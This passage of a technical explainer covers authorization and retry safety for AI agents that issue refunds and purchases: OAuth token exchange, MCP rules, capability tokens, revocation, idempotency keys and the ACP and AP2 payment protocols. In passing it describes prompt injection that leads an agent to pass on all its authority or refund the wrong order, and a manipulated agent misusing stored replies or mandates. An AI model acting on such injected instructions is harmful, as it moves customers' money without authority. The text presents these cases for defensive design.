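5. The broker attaches the new token to the refund request, and the refund service checks it before calling the payment company.

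The new token contains these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://refunds.shop.example",
  "sub": "dana@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "refund-agent@shop.example" },
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "exp": 1791367800
}
```

The `sub` field still identifies Dana, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent. The last line is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. Without the authorization server's check of the broker in step 3, anyone who stole Dana's token could exchange it for others.

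Without an exchange, the agent could replay Dana's own token. Services often can't distinguish an agent's actions from the user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards.

| Question | Agent replays Dana's token | Agent uses the new token |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the service's log? | Dana | Dana, with the agent acting for her |
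| Where does the token work? | Wherever Dana's token works | The refund service |
| What does it permit? | Whatever Dana's token permits | Creating refunds |
| How can the shop stop the agent? | Revoke Dana's token, which may also sign her out | Stop issuing tokens to the agent |

If Dana later denies having ordered a refund, the first log can't settle the matter.

Token exchange doesn't always produce this record, though. If the broker leaves out the `actor_token`, the new token identifies only Dana, and the agent's calls again look like hers. Even with an `actor_token`, the authorization server may leave the agent out of the new token. An operator who wants both names in the log therefore has to check that the tokens contain an `act` field.

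When an agent passes work to a subagent, the authorization server can nest one `act` field inside another. The outermost field identifies the actor making the request, and the inner ones identify who had the task before. But Jones and colleagues forbid services from using earlier actors to decide whether to allow a request, so the inner fields only help with investigations afterwards. For example, the refund service couldn't reject a request for having passed through an agent that reads strangers' emails.

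### What MCP requires

In MCP, the server that offers the tools receives the token. The July 2026 version of the protocol has several rules that narrow what a token can do:

- Model Context Protocol (2026) requires clients to name the server in the `resource` parameter when they request a token. The server must check that the authorization server issued the token specifically for it.
- Model Context Protocol (2026) advises servers to list the scopes that a resource requires, so that clients don't request more than they need.
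- Clients must store their login details separately for each authorization server and never use them with another, according to Model Context Protocol.
- When a reply from an authorization server includes the sender's identity, clients must check it, as the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains.
- A server must not forward a client's token to another API, a practice called token passthrough.

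The ban on passthrough protects against the confused deputy problem described earlier. Suppose Dana also uses another company's calendar tool, and that company's server receives her calendar token every time she checks a meeting. If the shop's refund service accepted any valid token for Dana, the calendar company could present that token and request refunds. The refund service would then be the confused deputy, because it would use the shop's payment credential for a company with no right to order refunds. The audience check prevents this because the refund service rejects a token whose `aud` field names the calendar server.

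Passthrough would undermine that check. If the refund service forwarded Dana's token to an accounting API, the API could accept the token only by ignoring that it was meant for another service. The API would then also have to accept the token from a thief, and it couldn't tell whether the refund service had checked the request first.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another version of the problem involving proxy servers. Suppose a proxy connects many clients to a document service under a single identity. Dana approves the proxy once, and the document service stores her choice. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy and sends Dana a link that starts a sign-in. When she opens it, the document service skips the approval page because she has already approved the proxy, and the proxy passes the resulting access to the attacker's client. The protocol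 therefore requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered client.

An MCP server that can't forward a token still has to call other services, and tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't define how it should get permission to do so on a user's behalf. Developers have asked for explicit support for token exchange, and companies are improvising until it arrives. South found the same gap in 2025. The exchange described above would fill it for the shop, because the refund service could trade Dana's token for a new one meant for the accounting API.

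The rules also protect only the servers that follow them, and authorization in MCP is optional. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that none had authentication. The scan predates the current rules, so it doesn't show how many servers follow them now.

### Whether OAuth is enough

Identity specialists disagree about whether agents need a new kind of token. South considers OAuth adequate when the user is present and the agent works within one trust domain, a group of systems that rely on the same authorities. The shop's refund agent fits that description. OAuth may fall short when agents work across companies, continue long after the user has left, or serve several people with different permissions at once. Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not long chains.

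Prakash goes further and proposes the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which uses capability tokens. A capability token carries its own permissions, and in AIP whoever holds one can narrow it before passing it on, without contacting the server that issued it. In the shop, the process could work like this:

1. Dana signs a first block that allows refunds of up to 120 dollars, at most two handovers, and no use after 6 p.m.
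2. The main agent passes the broken mug to a subagent and adds a signed block that limits the token to order 1182 and 40 dollars.
3. The refund service checks every signature and confirms that no block allows more than the one before it.

The subagent can't delete the 40-dollar limit because the signatures link each block to the previous one. An older design called macaroons also lets holders narrow their tokens, but any service that can check a macaroon has the secret needed to forge one. AIP avoids this by checking tokens with public keys.

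Prakash argues that OAuth lacks this kind of narrowing and that an exchanged token doesn't record the original chain of authority. The first point is largely right, since a standard access token can be narrowed only by asking the authorization server for a new one. The second is too strong, because nested `act` fields can record the whole chain. But that record is optional, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or checking it. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds that the existing standards don't identify the acting agent consistently across token types. Both documents are drafts that propose fixes within OAuth.

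A related IETF draft adapts transaction tokens for agents. These tokens carry the original user's identity through a series of services. According to Prakash, the draft adds fields for the agent and the person behind it, but works only within one trust domain. It also has no rules for narrowing authority, so each service receives the same authority as the one that called it. The tokens would help the shop trace a refund through its own systems, but wouldn't limit what the last service could do.

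Prakash's measurements suggest that capability tokens add little time or data. Checking a simple token took 0.049 milliseconds in one programming language and 0.189 in another. Each handover added 340 to 380 bytes, so five handovers add less than two kilobytes. In a test with several agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time.

AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, but only two of the six attack types, exceeding the permitted number of handovers and evading the audit record, needed the chained design to catch them. Prakash is the preprint's only author and tested his own system. He also chose the criteria for comparing AIP with ten alternatives, in which only AIP has all seven desired properties.

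Capability tokens also don't limit how much several agents can spend in total. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, give an example in which a user allows a travel agent, Atlas, to spend 5,000 dollars on a trip. Atlas then gives a flight-booking agent a token for 1,500 dollars. A service can easily check that 1,500 is less than 5,000. But if Atlas gave 1,500-dollar tokens to four agents, each token would pass the same check, and the agents could together spend 6,000 dollars. Enforcing the overall limit still requires the kind of shared spending record that capability tokens were supposed to make unnecessary.

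It can even be hard to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that the answer depends on the field the agents work in. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in OAuth, where permission to write may or may not include permission to read, depending on the service. A new token format can enforce a comparison between permissions, but a programmer still has to define it.

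OAuth with token exchange is enough for the refund agent, and a new protocol would add little. Letting the holder narrow a credential is more useful when a short-lived subagent belongs to another company, because the two companies may not share an authorization server. Even then, trusted code should do the narrowing. If the model decides how much authority to pass on, a prompt injection can make it pass on all of it. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore keep keys and signing in a separate module that the model can't read.

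### Choosing the limits before the task begins

The credential for Dana's refund is easy to limit because she knows the order and the amount before the agent starts. Many tasks can't be specified that precisely in advance. If she asks the agent to "sort out today's complaints", nobody knows which orders it will need until it has read the emails. Zhou and Zhang call this a basic difficulty because an agent needs enough permission to explore but not enough to do harm with what it finds.

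One way to narrow a credential is to choose its permissions after the task has been planned. Zhou and Zhang's *MiniScope* selects permissions that cover a proposed plan. It also handles the agent's requests during the session, so the agent never receives a reusable credential. For the complaints, the agent could start with permission to read today's emails and orders, then propose a list of refunds. Trusted code would request a token for each refund.

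A credential can be only as narrow as the permissions the service offers. If the payment company has one role for viewing and another for everything else, the smallest role that covers a refund also allows new charges. The credential's scope also depends on the agent's plan. If an agent proposes to export the whole customer database to find one address, it will get permission to do so unless something rejects the plan. *Prudentia*, another system in the survey, therefore gives the agent the rules before it plans, so it can choose an approach that needs fewer permissions.

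Other systems choose permissions by comparing their descriptions with the meaning of the task. El Helou and colleagues, whose work Zhou and Zhang also survey, issue tokens this way. A model may choose permissions that are too broad. Signatures can stop a subagent from widening those permissions, but can't show that they were appropriate in the first place.

### When people have to approve too much

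Narrow tokens can mean that people have to approve more requests. If the shop makes 300 refunds a day and Dana takes 20 seconds to approve each token, she spends 100 minutes a day on approvals. She will probably soon stop reading the requests. South warns that users could face thousands of requests as agents spread, and may start to approve them by reflex. Broad approval in advance avoids the interruptions, but gives the agent more authority than each task needs.

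To avoid asking Dana about every new token, the shop can write a rule that allows refunds of up to 50 dollars on the order under discussion, and let trusted code request a narrow token whenever the rule applies. Dana then sees only the requests the rule doesn't cover. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar system called *Janus*, which applies standing rules first and passes only the remaining calls to an assistant that can ask the user.

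South points out that limits on API tokens don't apply when an agent uses a web browser instead of the API, because it can click the same buttons as a person. If the shop's agent used the payment company's website through Dana's signed-in browser, it could do whatever her account allowed, even if the shop had narrowed every token to a single order.

### How quickly the shop can withdraw permission

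Suppose the shop discovers at 10:02 that an attacker controls the agent, whose token allows refunds of up to 50 dollars each and expires at 10:10. If the shop can't cancel the token, the attacker can take another 24,000 dollars in the remaining eight minutes. A one-minute token would limit the loss after the discovery to 3,000 dollars.

Revoking Dana's original token may not disable the new token that was exchanged for it. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange doesn't create a lasting link between the two. Some systems do pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't require it, so the shop has to find out how its own authorization server behaves before it relies on revocation in an emergency.

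Capability tokens make this problem worse if services check them without contacting another server. Subramanian and Sengupta acknowledge that such a token is extremely hard or even impossible to revoke. They recommend that services use an online checker to confirm that each token is still valid, and consider the extra delay acceptable in most cases. But this gives up part of the advantage over OAuth, because every request again depends on a server being reachable.

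Revocation can also block too much when agents share work. Suppose Dana and a colleague both authorise the same subagent to look up delivery dates, and the shop then withdraws Dana's permission. Blocking the subagent completely would also interrupt her colleague's work. *VERA*, another system that Zhou and Zhang describe, records who authorised whom and withdraws individual links in that record. The subagent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of permission remains, so the shop has to withdraw both permissions to stop it.

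## What happens when a retry is sent with a different or expired credential?

A token that limits the agent to refunds on one order doesn't stop it from making the same refund twice. Suppose the shop's token allows refunds of up to 50 dollars each on order 1182, which cost 120 dollars. The 40-dollar refund times out, and the agent sends it again without an idempotency key. Both requests are within the token's limits, so the customer receives 80 dollars. Adyen's *API idempotency* describes a default cap on the total refunded, but a repeated partial refund can fit under it.

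An idempotency key, however, doesn't check whether an action is authorized. If a prompt injection leads the agent to refund another customer's order, the key prevents a duplicate refund but doesn't block the first one. In Xu's study, a runtime with no protection against repeats blocked all 100 actions with invalid authority because it checked the authority before sending anything. A runtime without that check carried out all 100.

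| What the agent sends | Narrow credential only | Idempotency key only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The permitted 40-dollar refund, twice | 2 refunds | 1 refund | 1 refund |
| A forbidden refund, twice | 0 refunds | 1 refund | 0 refunds |

The shop needs both the idempotency key and the credential, but the two are linked. A service uses the credential to identify the caller, and it often needs the caller's identity to find the record for a key. A retry with the right key but the wrong credential can therefore look like a new refund request.

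### How a service decides whose key it is

Services usually look up a key within an account, which may have many credentials.

| Rules | Where a key counts as the same key | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe, API v1 | Within one account | At least 24 hours |
| Stripe, API v2 | Within one account or test environment, for the same API | 30 days |
| Adyen | Within one company account, but not across regions | At least 7 days |
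| Jena and Dalal's draft | Each service decides | Each service decides |

Stripe states the account rule explicitly only for API v2. For v1, it tells callers to choose keys that identify one operation within their account, which implies the same rule.

With account-wide lookup, the shop can replace a credential without losing its idempotency keys. If a service made the access token part of the lookup, the service would treat a retry sent with a new token as a new request. Jena and Dalal recommend combining the key with attributes of the client but don't specify which ones. A permanent client or account number would work, but not a token that changes every ten minutes.

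A retry with the same credential can still run on a different account. A Stripe request normally runs on the account that created the API key, but the `Stripe-Context` header can direct it to a related account. If a company that handles payments for many shops sends this header with the first attempt and a bug drops it from the retry, the retry runs on the company's own account. The idempotency key is new there, so the retry is treated as a new request. Cash App's region header creates the same risk.

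### A refund whose token expires

In this example, the broker's token expires at 10:10, just after the refund goes out.

| Time | What happens | Refunds made so far |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09:40 | The broker sends the refund with key K and token A | 0 |
| 10:09:41 | The payment company makes the refund, but the reply gets lost | 1 |
| 10:10:00 | Token A expires | 1 |
| 10:10:10 | The broker's request times out | 1 |
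| 10:10:11 | The broker retries with key K and token A and gets a 401 error | 1 |
| 10:10:12 | The broker retries with key K and a different credential | 1 or 2 |

The 401 ("unauthorized") clearly refuses the retry, but only the retry. Code that handles each reply separately could mark the refund as failed even though the customer already has her money. If an attempt's outcome is ambiguous, the ledger entry must stay open until the broker has evidence about that attempt.

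Since Stripe stores nothing when it rejects a bad credential, the broker can get a valid one and retry with key K. A program that creates a new key after every error would pay the customer twice here.

What happens at 10:10:12 depends on which credential the broker uses.

| Credential on the retry | Stripe, API v1 | Stripe, API v2 | Jena and Dalal's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New token for the same principal and account | Returns the saved response | Makes no new change and returns an updated response | Returns the first result, if the lookup uses a lasting identity |
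| (b) Another service account's credential, same payment account | Probably the same as (a) | The same as (a) | A replay or a new request, depending on the service |
| (b) Another service account's credential, different payment account | Probably a new request | A new request | A new request, if the lookup includes the account |

A service account is an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. The most dangerous version of (b) for the shop is a service that looks up keys by service account. When the retry uses a different service account, the service finds no record of key K, and if both accounts may refund order 1182, the customer receives another 40 dollars. If the retry's credential belongs to a different payment account, the refund would probably fail because the original charge isn't there. But a gift card or a bank transfer doesn't depend on an earlier charge, so it could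 be sent twice.

The new credential may also lack permissions that the old one had. The retry then gets a 403 ("forbidden"), and the client again learns nothing about the first attempt. Stripe lists an invalid API key, but not missing permissions, among its examples of errors that it doesn't store, so it's unclear from its documentation whether a retry with sufficient permissions would run or get the same 403. Jena and Dalal defer to each service's documentation on both codes.

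If a token is about to expire, a broker can avoid some of these errors by getting a new one before it sends the request. Most late retries will still need a new token, because a 24-hour idempotency key lasts as long as 144 consecutive ten-minute tokens.

### Who may read a stored reply

Looking up idempotency keys by account keeps one company from reading another's stored responses, but it doesn't protect programs within the same company from one another.

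Adyen warns that two credentials under one company account can read each other's stored responses by sending the same key, and recommends a random key for every request. Suppose the shop's payroll program and its support agent have separate credentials under one account, and the payroll program uses predictable keys such as `salary-2026-09-dana`. A manipulated support agent could send a request with that key and might receive the stored reply about Dana's pay.

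Comparing the request with the original makes guessing harder, because the attacker has to reproduce the request as well as the key. According to BookingSync's *Version 4.19.0* (2026), the company's API for managing holiday rentals used to return the unrelated first response when a client sent an old key with a different request. It now returns a 409 error.

The usual random key, a version-4 UUID, has about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so nobody will guess one. But people and programs can find keys in logs and ledgers, and Xu notes that the key is not a secret. Stripe advises against putting email addresses or other personal details in keys.

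This is a problem for keys made from an order and item number, which help two subagents produce the same key for the same broken mug. The shop can keep that advantage with a keyed hash, which mixes a secret into the calculation. Trusted code that has the secret always gets the same key for the same item, while an outsider can't compute the key.

An even safer design is for the service to search the whole account to decide whether a request is a repeat, then separately check whether this caller may read the stored reply. A caller without that permission would get an error with no details, and the refund still wouldn't happen twice.

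### Retrying after permission is withdrawn

An expired token normally means only that the broker needs a new one, but revocation may mean that someone has decided the agent should no longer act. Suppose the refund goes through at 10:00 but the reply gets lost, the shop withdraws the agent's permission at 10:05, and a retry arrives at 10:06.

There is a reasonable case for returning the stored reply. The agent had permission at 10:00, a replay moves no money, and the shop needs to know what happened. Adyen allows something close to this. A credential can still retrieve past responses after its access level is lowered, as long as the user still has the old keys.

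The saved reply to the original request may contain information that the shop has just decided the agent shouldn't see. Under Stripe's API v2, a retry can also rerun an operation that failed. If a service with such rules looked up the key before checking the credential, a caller without permission could cause a refund. Services should therefore check the current credential on every request, before looking up the key, and refuse a caller whose permission is gone.

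After the refusal, the shop still doesn't know whether the refund went through, so the broker should look it up with a separate read-only credential. An operator who revokes an agent's access in an emergency should keep that credential working. Otherwise, someone will have to sign in to the payment company's website to resolve the agent's unfinished refunds.

An approval can also expire or be withdrawn before the first attempt takes effect, while the agent is still reasoning. The change may still go through, because the database account that makes it can still write. He and Yu call this a "revoked-authority commit". Their design keeps the approval valid until the change is safely stored and saves a receipt with it, so a retry doesn't use up another approval. In their own tests, which covered 28 sequences of events, the prototype prevented every error they injected and added an average of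 3.22 milliseconds per commit. But the design needs the system that grants the approval to cooperate. A shop can't make a payment company wait while it checks with a manager, so it can only check just before sending and accept a small gap between the check and the payment.

### Why the broker should pin the key to the principal

The model doesn't see the credential, and the payment company doesn't know what the manager approved. The broker handles the key, the credential and the approved arguments, so it is the natural place to keep them together. It can add the principal and the approval to the ledger entry described earlier, then use that entry for every retry:

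```
retry(action):
    if key_too_old(action) or approval_withdrawn(action):
        return reconcile(action)

    token = get_token(action.principal, action.account)
    if no token:
        return reconcile(action)

    reply = send(action.request, action.key, token)
    if reply is 401 or 403:
        return reconcile(action)    # first attempt still unsettled
    return reply
```

The entry records the principal, not the token, because the token will expire and a stored copy could leak. The entry should also include any header that selects an account or region. If no token is available for the recorded principal, the broker must not use another service account's token, even if that account has permission to make refunds.

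He and Yu apply a similar rule to their database changes. Trusted code fixes the operation, its arguments and the required authority together. The model may request extra restrictions but can't remove or weaken the required ones.

A broker is already a valuable target, and adding the ledger makes a break-in worse. If a credential store and a separate ledger each have a 1% chance of a break-in in a given year, and the break-ins are independent, the chance that an attacker gets into both that year is 0.01%. If one program holds both, the chance is 1%. The attacker can then send refunds with the shop's credentials, giving each one a new key, or mark refunds as complete when they never went out, so that customers wait for money that isn't coming. Only the limits that the payment company enforces would still apply.

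An outage is less harmful. When its key store is unavailable, Adyen rejects requests that carry a key and marks the error as safe to retry. It tells customers that they can either pause or send the requests without keys. A broker that can't reach its ledger has the same two options. For refunds, pausing is better because a late refund is easier to fix than a double one.

### A purchase under the Agentic Commerce Protocol

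Protocols for purchases by agents have to combine idempotency keys with credentials. One example is the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which OpenAI and Stripe introduced in 2025 so that an agent could complete a purchase inside a ChatGPT conversation. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work*, OpenAI narrowed its use of the protocol to product discovery in March 2026. Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, cites an estimate that only about 30 merchants went live with the original checkout.

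The protocol's latest specification dates from April 2026, but its website documents slightly older versions. In those versions, an agent could buy a $27 mug as follows.

1. The agent creates a checkout session with the merchant, which returns the total and a session number.
2. The agent's platform exchanges the customer's card details for a payment token.
3. The agent sends a "complete" request with the payment token. The merchant takes the payment, creates an order and returns it.

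Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires the payment token to specify a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time, and permits only the `one_time` usage pattern. Because the token is limited to one merchant, a thief couldn't use it to buy from another shop.

The idempotency rules are looser. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout* lists the `Idempotency-Key` header as optional, but OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* requires merchants to test it before launch. If a "create" or "complete" request arrives again with the same key, the merchant must return the same result, or a 409 if the parameters have changed.

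Suppose the merchant sells the mug but its reply gets lost.

| What the agent sends next | What the merchant should do |
|---|---|
| The same request with the same key | Return the same order |
| The same key with a new payment token | Return a 409, because the request has changed |
| A new key, or none, for the same session | Return a 409, because the session is already complete |
| A new session with a new key and payment token | Sell a second mug |

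The new payment token causes a conflict because ACP puts it in the request body. If the old token expires before the retry, the platform may fetch another, and the merchant then receives the old idempotency key with different parameters. Sample calls for the April version on pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for Go software, still have the token in the body. Refreshing the credential that signs the agent in wouldn't cause this conflict, because that credential is sent in a header.

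Fetching the payment token can fail in a similar way. According to Checkout.com's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* reference, its version of that call returns a 409 if a key is reused with a different body. The body includes the token's expiry time, so a retry won't match if the platform recalculates "15 minutes from now" for each attempt. The platform has to save the original request and resend it exactly.

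After either 409, the agent should retrieve the checkout session, which shows whether the purchase is complete. It shouldn't start a new session, because neither the new payment token nor the new key would link that session to the old purchase. Only a ledger on the agent's side can show that both sessions are for the same mug.

The documented rules don't specify whether an idempotency key belongs to the agent's platform or to one of its credentials, so a merchant that replaces the platform's API key has to decide whether old idempotency keys are still valid. The rules also don't define when a one-time payment token counts as used, which matters if the payment fails halfway. xpay's *ACP — Agentic Commerce Protocol* lists guidance on how long merchants should keep idempotency keys as an open issue.

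### The same purchase under Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on mandates, signed records of what the customer or her agent has authorised. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* distinguishes an open mandate, which sets limits for a future purchase, from a closed mandate, which is for a specific checkout.

Suppose the customer asks her agent to buy the mug if the price falls below 30 dollars. Before going to bed, she uses a screen that no language model controls to approve open mandates containing her conditions. The mandates are tied to the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish.

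When the price drops to 27 dollars, the merchant signs the details of the checkout. The agent then signs two closed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each containing a hash of those details. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate against the customer's limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the purchase mandate, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code to make all these checks, even if a participant uses a language model to communicate.

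If the receipts get lost, the hash prevents a retry from changing the price, but two copies of the same mandate are equally valid. The specification sets no rule for idempotency keys and leaves the details of checkout requests to a separate commerce protocol. It also doesn't specify whether a merchant that receives the same closed mandate twice should return the earlier receipt. A merchant could easily recognise the repeat, since each receipt refers to the hash of its mandate.

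AP2's nearest equivalent is a rule that the agent must not present another open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the last one. This prevents the agent from using one approval for several purchases. If the receipt is lost, an agent that follows the rule can't try another shop, so the customer won't get two mugs but may get none. However, the specification also treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and a manipulated agent could ignore the rule and present her mandate to two merchants. If she uses only one credential provider, it sees both payment requests and is much better placed to refuse one.

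The idempotency key has to come from the commerce protocol. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google and Shopify developed. raghunathapalle's forum post *Agentic commerce integration using apigeex* reports that Google's team asked for an `Idempotency-Key` on one such integration, and mentions storing responses for 24 hours. The post covers only one integration, so it doesn't establish what Google asks of other merchants.

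A 24-hour key could easily outlast a short mandate. If the mug purchase succeeds at 2:00, the mandate expires at 2:15 and the agent retries at 2:20, a merchant that checks the mandate first will reject the retry. One that looks up the key first could respond with the existing order. AP2 doesn't specify which check comes first. After a rejection, the agent should check the original checkout's status with the merchant before asking the customer for a new mandate, because a new mandate would authorise a second mug.
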